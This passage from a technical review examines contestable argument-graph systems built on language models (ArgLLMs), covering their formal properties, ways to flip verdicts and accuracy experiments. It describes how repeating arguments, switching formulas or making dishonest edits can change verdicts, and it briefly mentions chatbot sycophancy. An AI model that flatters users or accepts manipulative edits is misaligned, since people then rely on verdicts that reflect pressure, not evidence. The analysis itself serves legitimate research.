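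Freedman and colleagues also define strict versions of their two properties, with $<$ and $>$ in place of $\le$ and $\ge$, so that every relevant edit must change the claim's strength. They state that quadratic energy satisfies these unless the claim's final strength is 1, but the strict properties also fail in other cases. If the claim's base score is 0 and its attackers are stronger than its supporters, its strength stays at 0 whatever the user does to the attackers, because the last term of the formula multiplies their effect by 0. An argument further from the claim blocks changes in the same way if it has a base score of 1 and more support than attack.

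If every base score lies strictly between 0 and 1, these problems disappear and DF-QuAD also satisfies the strict versions. A developer could get most of the benefit of the stricter guarantee by limiting scores to between 0.01 and 0.99.

A strict guarantee also sets no minimum on how much the claim's strength changes. Quadratic energy squares the difference between the two sides, so the strength barely changes when they are nearly balanced. In the cough example, the claim has a strength of 0.4998 before the user's edit and 0.504 after. The verdict changes from "false" to "true", as it does under DF-QuAD, but a display that rounds to whole percentages would show 50% both times.

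The choice of formula can also decide whether an objection succeeds. Alfano and colleagues use a graph about AI and jobs in which the main argument starts at 0.5 and has one attacker at 0.9 and two supporters at 0.1 and 0.2. Its final strength is 0.19 under DF-QuAD and 0.37 under quadratic energy, so an ArgLLM would return "false" with either formula. If a user lowers the attacker to 0.29, quadratic energy returns "true" because it adds the supporters to get 0.3, which is more than 0.29. DF-QuAD combines them to get 0.28 and still returns "false". ArgLLM-App lets users choose the formula, so in a close case someone could change the verdict by switching formulas, without disputing any argument.

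### Repeating an argument

The formulas use only scores and links, so a user can also change the verdict by repeating an argument. Suppose a claim starts at 0.5, with a supporter at 0.6 and an attacker at 0.7. DF-QuAD gives 0.45, so the verdict is "false". The user then adds the supporting argument again in different words, also at 0.6. The two supporters combine to 0.84, which raises the claim to 0.57 and changes the verdict to "true", even though the user has added no new information.

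Repetition also works for weak arguments. Seven versions of an argument at 0.3 have a combined strength of 0.92, enough to beat a single objection at 0.9. Quadratic energy is easier to exploit because it adds the strengths, so four versions reach 1.2. The second property guarantees that the extra copies never count against the user, unless an earlier step merges similar arguments.

### Finding the argument to change

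A user can try every slider in a graph with six arguments, but that takes too long in the 73-node graphs ArgLLM-App can generate. Freedman and colleagues suggest extracting explanations from large graphs, so that a person needs to check only the arguments that matter most.

One way to find them is to delete each argument in turn and see how much the claim's strength changes. Another is to compute the gradient, which is the sensitivity measured in the table above. A third is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages an argument's contribution over every possible selection of the other arguments.

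Sensitivity is quick to compute but describes only small changes. In the cough example, raising the score of "Few researchers have looked into it" from 0.3 initially raises the claim's score at a rate of 0.15. Once the argument's score passes 0.5, it outweighs the support for the argument it attacks, and the claim's score rises more than twice as fast. Raising the argument's score to the maximum of 1 would therefore bring the claim to 0.565. A user who assumed a constant rate of 0.15 would expect only 0.465 and might conclude that the argument can't change the verdict.

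These measures can also disagree about direction when an explanation compares two options. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) scores each argument by how far it favours one option over another. In its example, a program classifies an animal as a zebra because it has stripes and eats plants. The stripes explain why the answer is zebra rather than horse, and the diet explains why it is zebra rather than tiger. The paper proves that scores based on deletion always predict correctly whether removing an argument would widen or narrow the gap between two options. Scores based on sensitivity or Shapley values can get this wrong. Deletion scores are therefore the better guide for a user who intends to strike out an argument.

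Other methods show the user what to change. *CE-QArg* (Yin, Potyka and Toni, 2024) looks for changes to base scores that would give an argument a desired strength. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) generalises this to rankings. The user specifies the desired order of the options and which arguments may change, and the method searches for new base scores that produce that order. The best explanation has the smallest total change. The method suits decisions with several possible answers, and it can handle a single claim by requiring the claim to rank above an unconnected dummy argument fixed at 0.5.

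The smallest change that reverses a verdict isn't necessarily the best-reasoned one. In the cough example, reversing the verdict through any one argument requires shifting its score by at least 0.35, while the claim's own starting score only has to rise by about 0.19, from 0.5 to just above 0.69. A method that looked for the smallest single edit would therefore select the claim's starting score, which amounts to asserting the conclusion more confidently without changing any argument. A developer can prevent this by excluding the claim's own score from the scores that may change.

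Sometimes no explanation exists, for instance when none of the changeable arguments has a path to the options, so changing them cannot affect the ranking. Kampik and colleagues tested their search on randomly generated graphs arranged in layers. They used 100 graphs of each of four shapes, with either three or eight options in the last layer. The table gives their results for DF-QuAD. The results for quadratic energy and one other formula were broadly similar.

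| Arguments that may change | Searches that found the desired ranking |
|---|---|
| All | 99–100% |
| Middle layers only, three options | 83–87% |
| Middle layers only, eight options | 24–33% |
| First layer only | 0–3% |

When a search fails, the user doesn't learn whether the ranking is impossible or the search missed it. The result in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because a user who can change every score can always set the options' own scores in the desired order and everything else to 0. The lower rows are closer to a real dispute, in which a person objects to particular reasons. In those rows, the outcome depends heavily on where those reasons are in the graph.

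All these methods deal with a possible change. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (2025) instead identifies which of several edits already made to a graph changed its ranking, which would help someone check another person's edits.

### Changing the weight of a link

A user may accept that an argument is true but think it has little to do with the claim. An ordinary argument graph can't represent this objection separately, because the base score covers both truth and relevance. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) studies graphs in which every link has its own weight from 0 to 1. The formula multiplies each attacker's or supporter's strength by the weight of its link before combining it with the others. The base score can then represent belief in the argument, and the weight its relevance.

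Yin and colleagues define the contestability problem as finding link weights that give an argument exactly a desired strength $s$. They first prove which strengths are possible. Giving every support link a weight of 1 and every attack link a weight of 0 produces the maximum. Reversing these weights on the links directly into the argument produces the minimum. Every value in between is possible if the formula for computing strength is continuous.

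In the cough example under DF-QuAD, this gives a range from 0.075 to 0.92. A user can therefore move the claim from almost certainly false to almost certainly true just by deciding what is relevant, without changing any base score.

The range can also be narrow. Yin and colleagues describe a film with a computed rating of 0.827 and a user who would prefer 0.3. Acting and themes support the rating, and writing counts against it. By their published figures, switching off both supporters and giving the attacker full weight would lower the rating only to about 0.78. The rating stays high because of the film's own base score, which weights cannot change, so no choice of weights can produce the 0.3 this user wants.

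When a solution exists, the algorithm searches for it in small steps. It changes each link's weight by 0.00001, records the effect on the argument's strength, and restores the weight. It then adjusts all the weights at once, in proportion to their effects, and repeats until the strength is within 0.01 of the target. If it stops making progress, it restarts from a different point.

Yin and colleagues tested the algorithm on random graphs with 10 to 100 arguments, 100 graphs of each size, and on denser graphs shaped like small neural networks. It reached the target every time. Average running times stayed below 1.5 seconds on the random graphs and reached 12.5 seconds on the denser ones. However, the target was always the midpoint of the possible range, so a solution always existed and extreme targets were not tested. The algorithm may also adjust every weight in the graph, so its answer could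 be hard for a user to justify or even read. The tests involved no people, and Yin and colleagues leave user studies to future work.

### Mistaken and dishonest objections

The two properties hold for every change of score, including a wrong one. The user in the cough example changed the verdict to "true" by dismissing the point that many traditional remedies do not work. That point is reasonable, and the user offered no evidence about milk, but the formula responded exactly as it would to a sound correction. A company that sells milk could deliberately make the same edit, and the tools for finding the most effective change would help it find that edit faster.

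The strengths offer little protection because they don't measure truth. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* describes the strengths in its own system as "comparison scores, not calibrated probabilities". When an edit raises a claim's strength from 0.36 to 0.53, the new figure reflects what the user entered and doesn't mean that the claim has become 17 percentage points more likely.

DF-QuAD cannot reject a bad objection because it never processes the objection's content, whereas a chatbot can, though sycophancy makes it unreliable at doing so. An ArgLLM therefore accepts every edit, including bad ones that only the user can catch. In this respect it is more compliant than the models that critics call sycophantic.

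Prompting gives no comparable assurance to a user who is right. In tests by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, even Gemini 3 Flash left a few planted errors uncorrected after a complaint, and a user can't tell in advance which errors will remain. With an argument graph, the user can calculate an edit's result before making it. If the result falls short, the user can see which other argument is preventing the change.

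An edit to the graph is also easier for other people to check than an objection in a chat. If the system keeps the original graph, a colleague or regulator can see that someone cut a score from 0.6 to 0.1, ask why and restore the old value. In a chat, a reviewer can read the objection but can't isolate its effect on the answer. This kind of oversight depends on things the formula doesn't provide, such as a record of changes and a rule about who may make them.

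The guarantee also applies only to the graph the user corrects. Changing a score does not change the language model, which can produce the same bad argument with the same high score for the next claim unless the system carries the correction over. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) tries to carry corrections over for medical treatments.

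## Accuracy tests with a single model

The proofs hold whatever scores the language model gives the arguments, so only experiments can show how often an ArgLLM's verdicts are right before a user disputes them. The main experiments are in the paper that introduced the method, which appeared at the 2025 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

### Claims, models and comparison methods

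Freedman and colleagues built three sets of claims from collections of questions and answers. TruthfulClaim comes from TruthfulQA and covers common misconceptions. StrategyClaim comes from StrategyQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. MedClaim comes from MedQA, a collection of medical board exam questions, and its claims include background information about a case. Language models turned each question and answer into a statement, and the researchers checked and corrected them by hand. Each test set has 500 claims, half of them true, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.50.

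The seven main models were Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. The larger GPT-4o ran on MedClaim only. All eight date from 2024 or earlier and are weak by the standards of late 2026. The five open models ran in compressed form on two consumer graphics cards.

Each model also judged the claims without an argument graph, in three ways. In direct questioning, it answered "true" or "false". In the confidence baseline, it gave a number from 0 to 100, and anything above 50 counted as "true". The third method was chain of thought. The ArgLLM ran in four variants, combining a neutral or estimated claim score with one or two layers of arguments.

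| Accuracy | Direct question | Confidence | Chain of thought | Neutral, depth 1 | Neutral, depth 2 | Estimated, depth 1 | Estimated, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulClaim, average of seven models | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| StrategyClaim, average of seven models | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| MedClaim, average of seven models | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
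| TruthfulClaim, GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| StrategyClaim, GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| MedClaim, GPT-4o mini | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| MedClaim, GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

Freedman and colleagues' conclusion that ArgLLMs perform comparably with chain of thought is generous. At depth 1 with an estimated claim score, the ArgLLM was more accurate than chain of thought in four of the 22 combinations of model and dataset, equally accurate in one and less accurate in 17. The average shortfall for the seven main models was about two percentage points, and the largest was ten (GPT-3.5 Turbo on MedClaim, 0.57 against 0.67). With a neutral claim score at depth 1, the ArgLLM was less accurate in all 22. An accuracy measured on 500 claims has a margin of error of roughly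 four points either way, so many of the individual gaps could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why nearly all of them favour chain of thought.

Adding a second layer of arguments changed average accuracy little, raising it by about one point from a neutral start and lowering it by about half a point from an estimated one. With an estimated start, the second layer also increases the number of prompts from five to thirteen. It gives a user more to dispute, but these results give no reason to expect better verdicts.

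The choice of formula affected accuracy even less. Freedman and colleagues repeated the experiments with quadratic energy and describe the results as slightly worse than DF-QuAD's, but averaged over the seven main models, the two formulas differ by half a point or less in every variant. At depth 1 with a neutral claim score, they give identical results because both return "true" whenever the supporter has a higher score than the attacker. A developer can therefore choose quadratic energy, which responds to more of a user's edits, with almost no loss of accuracy.

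### What the arguments add to the model's opinion

The confidence baseline and the estimated claim score come from nearly the same prompt. The difference in accuracy between the baseline and an ArgLLM that starts from the estimated score is therefore a fair measure of what the arguments contribute.

| Model and dataset | Confidence alone | Confidence and arguments (depth 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, TruthfulClaim | 0.79 | 0.81 |
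| GPT-4o mini, StrategyClaim | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o mini, MedClaim | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, MedClaim | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral, TruthfulClaim | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Mistral, TruthfulClaim | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Mistral, MedClaim | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3, MedClaim | 0.56 | 0.53 |

Adding arguments raised accuracy in ten of the 22 combinations, left it the same in six and lowered it in six. The average gain across all 22 was about a third of a percentage point.

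The largest gains were for Mixtral and Mistral on TruthfulClaim, but Freedman and colleagues had chosen their prompts by testing these two models on other claims from TruthfulClaim and StrategyClaim. In that pilot, the chosen prompts raised Mixtral's accuracy on TruthfulClaim from 0.745 to 0.795. On MedClaim, which was not used to choose the prompts, the arguments made both models slightly less accurate. For the other five models, the average gain on TruthfulClaim was close to zero. The method may well suit Mixtral, but the experiments can't separate that effect from the effect of using prompts chosen partly for how well they worked with Mixtral.

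Two methods can be equally accurate while getting different claims right. GPT-4o mini scored 0.74 on StrategyClaim with and without arguments, which is about 370 correct verdicts out of 500 each time. The arguments may have changed no verdicts, or they may have corrected as many as 130 and spoiled another 130. A count of changed verdicts would show which happened. If the arguments changed almost none, users who read them are reading material that had little effect on the result, whereas if they changed many, they have real influence but are no more reliable than the model's first opinion. Large numbers of changes seem unlikely where the model's initial confidence is high, since attack must exceed support by about 0.44 to overturn a claim that starts at 0.9.

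### Arguments on their own

With a neutral claim score, the model's own estimate of whether the claim is true no longer affects the result directly, so accuracy depends on the arguments and their scores. These do carry information, since both models tested on MedClaim did better than guessing. GPT-4o reached an accuracy of 0.74, which is 24 points above guessing, compared with 35 points above when questioned directly. GPT-4o mini was 12 points above guessing, compared with 24 when questioned directly.

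In 20 of the 22 combinations, using arguments at depth 1 was less accurate than using the model's confidence alone. Both exceptions came from Gemma 7B, which did slightly better with arguments on TruthfulClaim and equally well on StrategyClaim, though its accuracy was low throughout. A model that would have given the right answer can get it wrong when it has to argue both sides and score the arguments.

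The faulty prompt that could suppress attacks on false claims explains little of the shortfall. Zhou and colleagues corrected it and ran Gemma 2 and GPT-4o mini on the same 500 claims per dataset. When the models scored arguments in the original way, all 24 accuracies were within three points of the earlier ones. This close match also suggests that the results are fairly stable from run to run.

A more likely cause is the scoring. The model rates each argument without seeing the opposing one, and a fluent argument for a false claim can get a high score. Freedman and colleagues suggest that even powerful models may be limited at writing and scoring arguments unless they are trained for the task. *ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the problem to using one model for both jobs, because a model tends to favour its own output. Letting a model rate the claim as well as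 the arguments added about 13 points on average in a version with several models that *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested on the same three datasets.

A developer therefore has to choose between the neutral claim score, which gives users the most control but is less accurate, and the estimated claim score, which recovers most of the accuracy by bringing back an unexplained number from the model.

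### Four ways of scoring an argument

If scoring is the weak point, a better scoring method should raise accuracy. Zhou and colleagues compared the original method, asking the model for a number, with three methods based on ten samples from the model. All three compare the samples using a separate classifier trained to recognise whether one text follows from another or contradicts it.

Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning. Two samples belong together if each follows from the other. The method adds up the probabilities of the samples in each group $c$ to get $p(c)$, and measures how widely the probability is spread:

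$$SE = -\sum_c p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

If all ten samples mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they have ten different, equally likely meanings, it is $\log 10 \approx 2.3$, and the argument gets a low score. The calculation needs the probabilities the model gives to individual words, which were not available for GPT-4o mini.

Eccentricity treats the ten samples as points in a network, with stronger connections between samples that follow from each other. A standard technique from graph theory then places similar samples close together. The uncertainty is how far the samples lie from their common centre.

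LUQ, short for long-text uncertainty quantification, looks at both agreement and contradiction. For each pair of samples, the classifier produces one value for "follows from", $l_e$, and one for "contradicts", $l_c$. The similarity of the pair is

$$\frac{e^{l_e}}{e^{l_e} + e^{l_c}}$$

and a high average similarity means low uncertainty. The full method works sentence by sentence, but Zhou and colleagues used a simplified version that compares whole texts.

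The argument graph requires scores between 0 and 1, but none of the three sampling methods is guaranteed to produce them. The researchers therefore sorted each method's outputs into 20 groups of equal size and spread the groups across that range. A score of 0.8 means only that an argument ranks above roughly 80% of the others in the experiment. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this step probably hurt the sampling methods' performance, so the comparison is not entirely fair.

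The 36 configurations combined three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini), the three datasets and the four ArgLLM variants. Asking the model for a number was the best method in 25 configurations, leading the next best by up to 14.6 points. In the other 11, it was never more than 2.8 points behind the best method. LUQ came first in ten configurations, including all four for Llama 3.1 on StrategyClaim, so the best method may depend on the model and the type of claim.

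The averages across configurations show where the scoring method matters.

| Scoring method | Neutral claim score | Estimated claim score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a number | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LUQ | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Eccentricity | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy (Llama and Gemma only) | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Asking for a number (Llama and Gemma only) | 0.62 | 0.65 |

With a neutral claim score, eccentricity was no more accurate than chance, and its accuracy fell as low as 0.45 for Gemma 2 on StrategyClaim. With an estimated claim score, average accuracy was 0.64, even though the eccentricity scores were the same and nearly useless. That accuracy was mostly due to the claim's own score, which always came from asking the model.

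Gemma 2 on TruthfulClaim is the clearest case. At depth 1, semantic entropy gave an accuracy of 0.516 from a neutral start, so the argument scores carried almost no information. With an estimated claim score, accuracy was 0.746, slightly higher than the 0.732 from asking the model for a number. In the AAAI experiments, the same model had scored 0.74 on the same claims by stating its confidence, without any arguments. A developer could therefore get respectable accuracy from a system whose argument scores are close to noise. The neutral setting is more useful for judging whether the arguments are worth disputing.

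Bad scores can lower accuracy in the estimated setting. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on TruthfulClaim at depth 1 fell from 0.816 to 0.722 when the scores came from eccentricity instead of from asking the model for a number.

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the claim's final strength is a sensible probability. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the final strength and the correct answer (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. A system that returned 0.5 for every claim would score 0.25. Even when the model scored arguments by giving a number, the ArgLLM scored above 0.25 in 11 of the 36 configurations, all with Llama 3.1 or Gemma 2, while with GPT-4o mini it always scored below 0.25.

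For Llama 3.1 on TruthfulClaim at depth 1, switching from a neutral to an estimated claim score raised accuracy from 0.626 to 0.664 but worsened the Brier score from 0.217 to 0.253. The errors were more extreme, so a user deciding which verdicts to check might skip a wrong one because it has a final strength of, say, 0.95.

The study's only task was sorting claims into true and false. The significance tests account for which claims were in the sample. But each configuration ran only once, so the tests can't measure how much the results would change if the model wrote new arguments.

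### Newer models

The original group's 2026 work on training comes closest to repeating the AAAI experiments on newer models. Freedman and colleagues compared their trained system with an untrained ArgLLM of the same design, which also started from a neutral claim score. Because "uncertain" was a third answer, guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.33. One test set combined StrategyClaim with debatable claims. The other, AVeriTeC, contains real-world claims, and its figures are accuracies averaged over the three answers.

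| Model and method | StrategyClaim and debatable claims | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, direct question | 0.635 | 0.454 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained ArgLLM | 0.585 | 0.406 |
| Qwen3-8B, every argument scored 0.5 | 0.555 | 0.405 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, direct question | 0.524 | 0.444 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, untrained ArgLLM | 0.492 | 0.364 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, every argument scored 0.5 | 0.404 | 0.370 |

The untrained ArgLLM again did worse than a direct question. In the rows with a fixed score of 0.5, the verdict depends only on how many arguments the model wrote for each side. For example, three supporting arguments and one attacking argument give combined strengths of 0.875 and 0.5 and a final strength of about 0.69, so the claim counts as true. On AVeriTeC, the fixed scores did as well as the model's own, so the model's scores, which a user could change, added nothing to accuracy there on average.

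Training narrowed the gap between ArgLLMs and direct methods. The best trained scorer for Qwen3-8B reached 0.677 on the first test set, compared with 0.659 for a model trained to answer directly, though the margins of error overlap. On AVeriTeC, the best trained ArgLLM reached 0.471, just below the best direct method at 0.485. Scores from ordinary prompting therefore seem to be a weakness that developers can reduce. Gemma-4-E4B gained less from the same training and stayed below direct questioning on both sets.

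Both models are small. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) reports a similar gap with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on predicting the outcomes of debates, where an ArgLLM with a neutral claim score reached 66% at depth 1 and direct questioning reached 74%. The loss of accuracy from a neutral starting score is therefore not limited to the models of 2024. It is harder to guess how a leading 2026 model would perform on the original three datasets. Such a model would probably answer most of the claims correctly when asked directly, which would leave little room for the arguments to improve accuracy.

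### How many verdicts a user would have to correct

Nobody disputed an argument in any of these experiments, so the accuracies are for the initial verdicts, before a user contests anything. Contesting the arguments could make the verdicts more or less accurate.

The starting point does set a target. Suppose an ArgLLM has accuracy $a$ and direct questioning has a higher accuracy $b$. If users correct a share $c$ of the wrong verdicts and spoil a share $s$ of the right ones, the ArgLLM catches up when

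$$(1 - a)\,c - a\,s \ge b - a$$

On MedClaim, GPT-4o gives 75 wrong verdicts out of 500 when questioned directly and 130 in the neutral setting at depth 1. To match the accuracy of direct questioning, users in the neutral setting would have to correct 42% of the wrong verdicts if they left every right verdict alone, or 57% if they changed 5% of the right verdicts to wrong ones. With an estimated claim score, GPT-4o gives 85 wrong verdicts, and the corresponding figures are 12% and 36%. These are minimum targets, because users who get a direct answer can also notice errors and object.

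Finding the wrong verdicts is harder because a correct verdict can rest on bad arguments. If GPT-4o's arguments settled some MedClaim cases correctly and were no better than a coin toss in the rest, an accuracy of 0.74 would mean that 240 cases were settled and 260 were decided by chance, 130 of them correctly. About a third of the correct verdicts would then rest on arguments that had no bearing on the truth. The real pattern is surely less tidy, but accuracy can't rule out something like it. A user who rightly disputes a bad argument in one of those 130 cases may turn a correct verdict into a wrong one.

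## Tests with several models, retrieved evidence and outside researchers

In the single-model tests, an ArgLLM usually gave worse verdicts than the same model did when asked directly. Later systems add resources such as arguments from other models, a stronger scorer or documents to argue from. The Imperial group built two of these systems, and researchers in Germany, South Korea and China built others. The Chinese team also retested the earlier methods.

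### Merging the arguments of three models

MArgE, which Ng and colleagues developed at Imperial, uses three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini, to generate arguments about the same claim. Each model writes up to three arguments, choosing how many to write and which side each one takes. At depth 2, each model does the same for every argument it wrote, so the merged graph can hold up to 36 arguments. GPT-4o mini then scores each argument with one of seven labels, from "certain" (0.95) to "uncertain" (0.05), and DF-QuAD computes the verdict.

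A drawback of letting the models choose sides is that their opinions influence the result through the number of arguments on each side, even when the claim starts at 0.5. The prompts for Llama and Phi tell the model to write mostly agreeing arguments if it thinks the claim is true, and mostly disagreeing ones if it thinks the claim is false. A user who sees three supporting arguments and no objection therefore can't conclude that the model looked for objections and found none.

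Ng and colleagues tried two ways of combining arguments from different models. The simple way keeps every argument, while semantic merging turns each argument into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and joins arguments from different models if their numbers are close enough. Keeping every argument was at least as accurate in all 12 comparisons, and 0.8 percentage points more accurate on average, even though semantic merging should reduce DF-QuAD's double counting of repeated points. One possible reason is that when separate models make the same point, the repetition is some evidence for it, as in a vote. Semantic merging still makes disputes easier, because a user can lower one score instead of finding three versions of the same argument.

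The table gives accuracy on the three datasets from the original ArgLLM experiments. GPT-4o mini scored the arguments in all the ArgLLM and MArgE rows, but it rated the claim itself only in the rows marked "estimated".

| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the three small models | 0.710 | 0.652 | 0.602 |
| Majority vote of the small models | 0.724 | 0.642 | 0.570 |
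| Majority vote of three ArgLLMs, neutral, depth 1 | 0.683 | 0.661 | 0.568 |
| MArgE, neutral, depth 1 | 0.715 | 0.695 | 0.580 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 0.802 | 0.794 | 0.760 |
| Majority vote of three ArgLLMs, estimated, depth 1 | 0.823 | 0.782 | 0.682 |
| MArgE, estimated, depth 1 | 0.837 | 0.797 | 0.715 |
| MArgE, estimated, depth 2 | 0.837 | 0.804 | 0.733 |

Merging the arguments scored one to three points higher than voting on the verdicts at depth 1. A vote gives a narrow verdict the same weight as a clear one, whereas a merged graph keeps the strength of each argument.

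From a neutral start, MArgE was 9 to 18 points less accurate than GPT-4o mini, the model that scored its arguments. When GPT-4o mini also rated the claim, MArgE at depth 2 beat it by 3.5 points on TruthfulClaim and 1.0 on StrategyClaim, but was 2.7 points less accurate on MedClaim, possibly because the small models have too little medical knowledge. Ng and colleagues don't report how accurate GPT-4o mini's rating of the claim was by itself, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the arguments.

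Other variations mattered less than rating the claim. A second layer of arguments lowered accuracy by 1.2 points when the claim started with a neutral score and raised it by 0.9 when that score was estimated. Asking a model to find extra links between existing arguments lowered accuracy on StrategyClaim in all four settings. Quadratic energy lost almost no accuracy in the original experiments, but here it was three to six points less accurate than DF-QuAD when the claim score was estimated. A developer who prefers it because it responds to more of a user's edits may therefore lose accuracy in graphs with many arguments.

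### Structured arguments and free debate

Ng and colleagues also compared MArgE with an unstructured debate, in which two of the small models argue for three rounds and GPT-4o mini decides from the transcript. One debater defends the correct answer and the other opposes it. Accuracy depended heavily on which model defended the correct answer. With Llama and Phi on TruthfulClaim, it was 0.82 to 0.84 when Llama did and 0.59 to 0.68 when Phi did. MArgE scored 0.82 with the same two models.

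In its best arrangement, debate slightly outscored MArgE on TruthfulClaim for two of the three pairs of models. In practice, nobody could choose that arrangement without already knowing which side was correct. Averaged over the four arrangements, debate scored between 0.73 and 0.75 on TruthfulClaim, compared with 0.81 to 0.83 for MArgE at depth 1. GPT-4o mini scored 0.80 alone, so on average debate made the judge less accurate.

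MArgE sends GPT-4o mini a separate prompt for every argument. At depth 1, this uses about 3,600 to 4,000 input tokens (word fragments) per claim, roughly eight times as many as debate. Depth 2 uses more than 11,000. Ng and colleagues estimate that scoring several arguments in one prompt would cut the input by about 70%, perhaps with a small loss of accuracy.

### Forecasting with several agents

Claims about the future are a harder test, because the answer cannot be in a model's training data. Gorur, Rago and Toni (2026), in *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*, used 2,923 claims from the forecasting site Good Judgment Open and 388 from a similar site, Metaculus. They built three kinds of agent, meaning separate systems that each produce an argument graph:

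- An ordinary ArgLLM argues from what its language model already knows.
- A retrieval ArgLLM first receives summaries of the five most relevant articles from the *New York Times* or the *Guardian*, and writes its arguments with them in view.
- An argument-mining agent writes nothing. It uses each article summary as an argument, and a model labels the summary as supporting the claim, attacking it or neither.

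To combine two graphs, the system starts at the claim and works down layer by layer. It joins two arguments if both attack or both support the same parent and their similarity is at least 0.5. The joined argument gets either the average or the highest of the original scores. An example from the paper shows the effect of averaging. The last row gives the final strengths, calculated with DF-QuAD.

| | First agent | Second agent | Combined graph |
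|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker making the same point | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| Supporters making different points | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 and 0.4 |
| Similar arguments backing the attacker | None | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Claim's final strength from 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.66 |

The agents disagree, and the combined graph gives the same answer as the first agent. Under this rule, agreement between agents adds no weight. If two agents make the same point at 0.6, the joined argument stays at 0.6.

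Gorur and colleagues prove that the combined graph is still a tree and that every argument stays on its original side. The contestability proofs therefore apply to a user's edits to the combined graph, but not to arguments the user adds before the merge. Suppose a supporting argument has a score of 0.8 and the user adds a similar one at 0.4. Averaging gives the merged argument a score of 0.6, so the user's extra support weakens the claim. Taking the highest score would avoid this.

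The next table gives accuracy at depth 1 for the six base models. The last column adds retrieval from the *Guardian*.

| Base model | Good Judgment Open, neutral | Good Judgment Open, estimated | Metaculus, neutral | Metaculus, estimated | Metaculus, neutral, with articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 67% | 70% | 66% | 74% | 69% |
| Mistral | 65% | 71% | 61% | 70% | 79% |
| Gemma | 73% | 57% | 76% | 73% | 80% |
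| Gemma 2 | 79% | 77% | 68% | 66% | 81% |
| Llama 3 | 78% | 75% | 81% | 65% | 79% |
| GPT-4o mini | 74% | 69% | 81% | 74% | 79% |

Without articles, the neutral claim score did better than the estimated one in eight of the 12 comparisons, the reverse of the usual pattern in fact-checking. A plausible explanation is that a model's confidence about events after its training is a poor guide to whether they happened, so removing it from the calculation does no harm. Another is that a tie counts as "false", which helps if most of the predicted events didn't happen. Gorur and colleagues compare argument-based systems only with each other, so it is unclear whether direct questioning would have done better.

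Articles helped on Metaculus, most of all for Mistral. Some of the gain may come from looking up the answer, since the system could use any article dated before a question closed, and a late article may make the outcome obvious. On Good Judgment Open, articles often made little difference or made results worse. With *New York Times* articles and an estimated claim score, Llama 3 fell from 75% to 44%. The argument-mining agents did worse still on that dataset, at 29% to 49%. These agents gave news summaries very low scores, probably because the summaries mostly report events and don't argue for anything.

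Combining two ordinary ArgLLMs seldom beat using the better one alone. Llama 3 was paired with four other models on two datasets, with two kinds of claim score. Averaging at depth 1 beat both partners in two of these 16 cases, by one point each time. At depth 2 on Good Judgment Open, from a neutral start, Llama 3 scored 63% and Mixtral 56% separately, but the pair scored 43%. Gorur and colleagues blame such losses on irrelevant arguments in the second layer. Adding two retrieval agents to an ordinary one gave better results, though the three together did not always beat the best of them.

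The mixed results may come from a lack of variety, since the two newspapers often led the agents to similar arguments. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found that forecasting agents with identical evidence tend to follow one another and do little better than a single agent. Extra agents are more likely to help if each has information the others lack.

### Retrieved passages as arguments

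Language models usually get outside evidence through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search tool finds relevant passages and the model reads them before answering. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) instead turns the passages into an argument graph. Most of the team works in Germany, although Nico Potyka has also published with the Imperial group.

ArgRAG retrieves five or ten passages for a claim and treats each as an argument with a base score of 0.5. A language model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, and the system drops the irrelevant ones. The model then looks for pairs of passages that support or contradict each other, and the system links each pair in both directions. These links create loops, so the system recalculates the arguments' strengths under quadratic energy until they settle. If every passage is irrelevant,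 ArgRAG asks the model for a direct answer.

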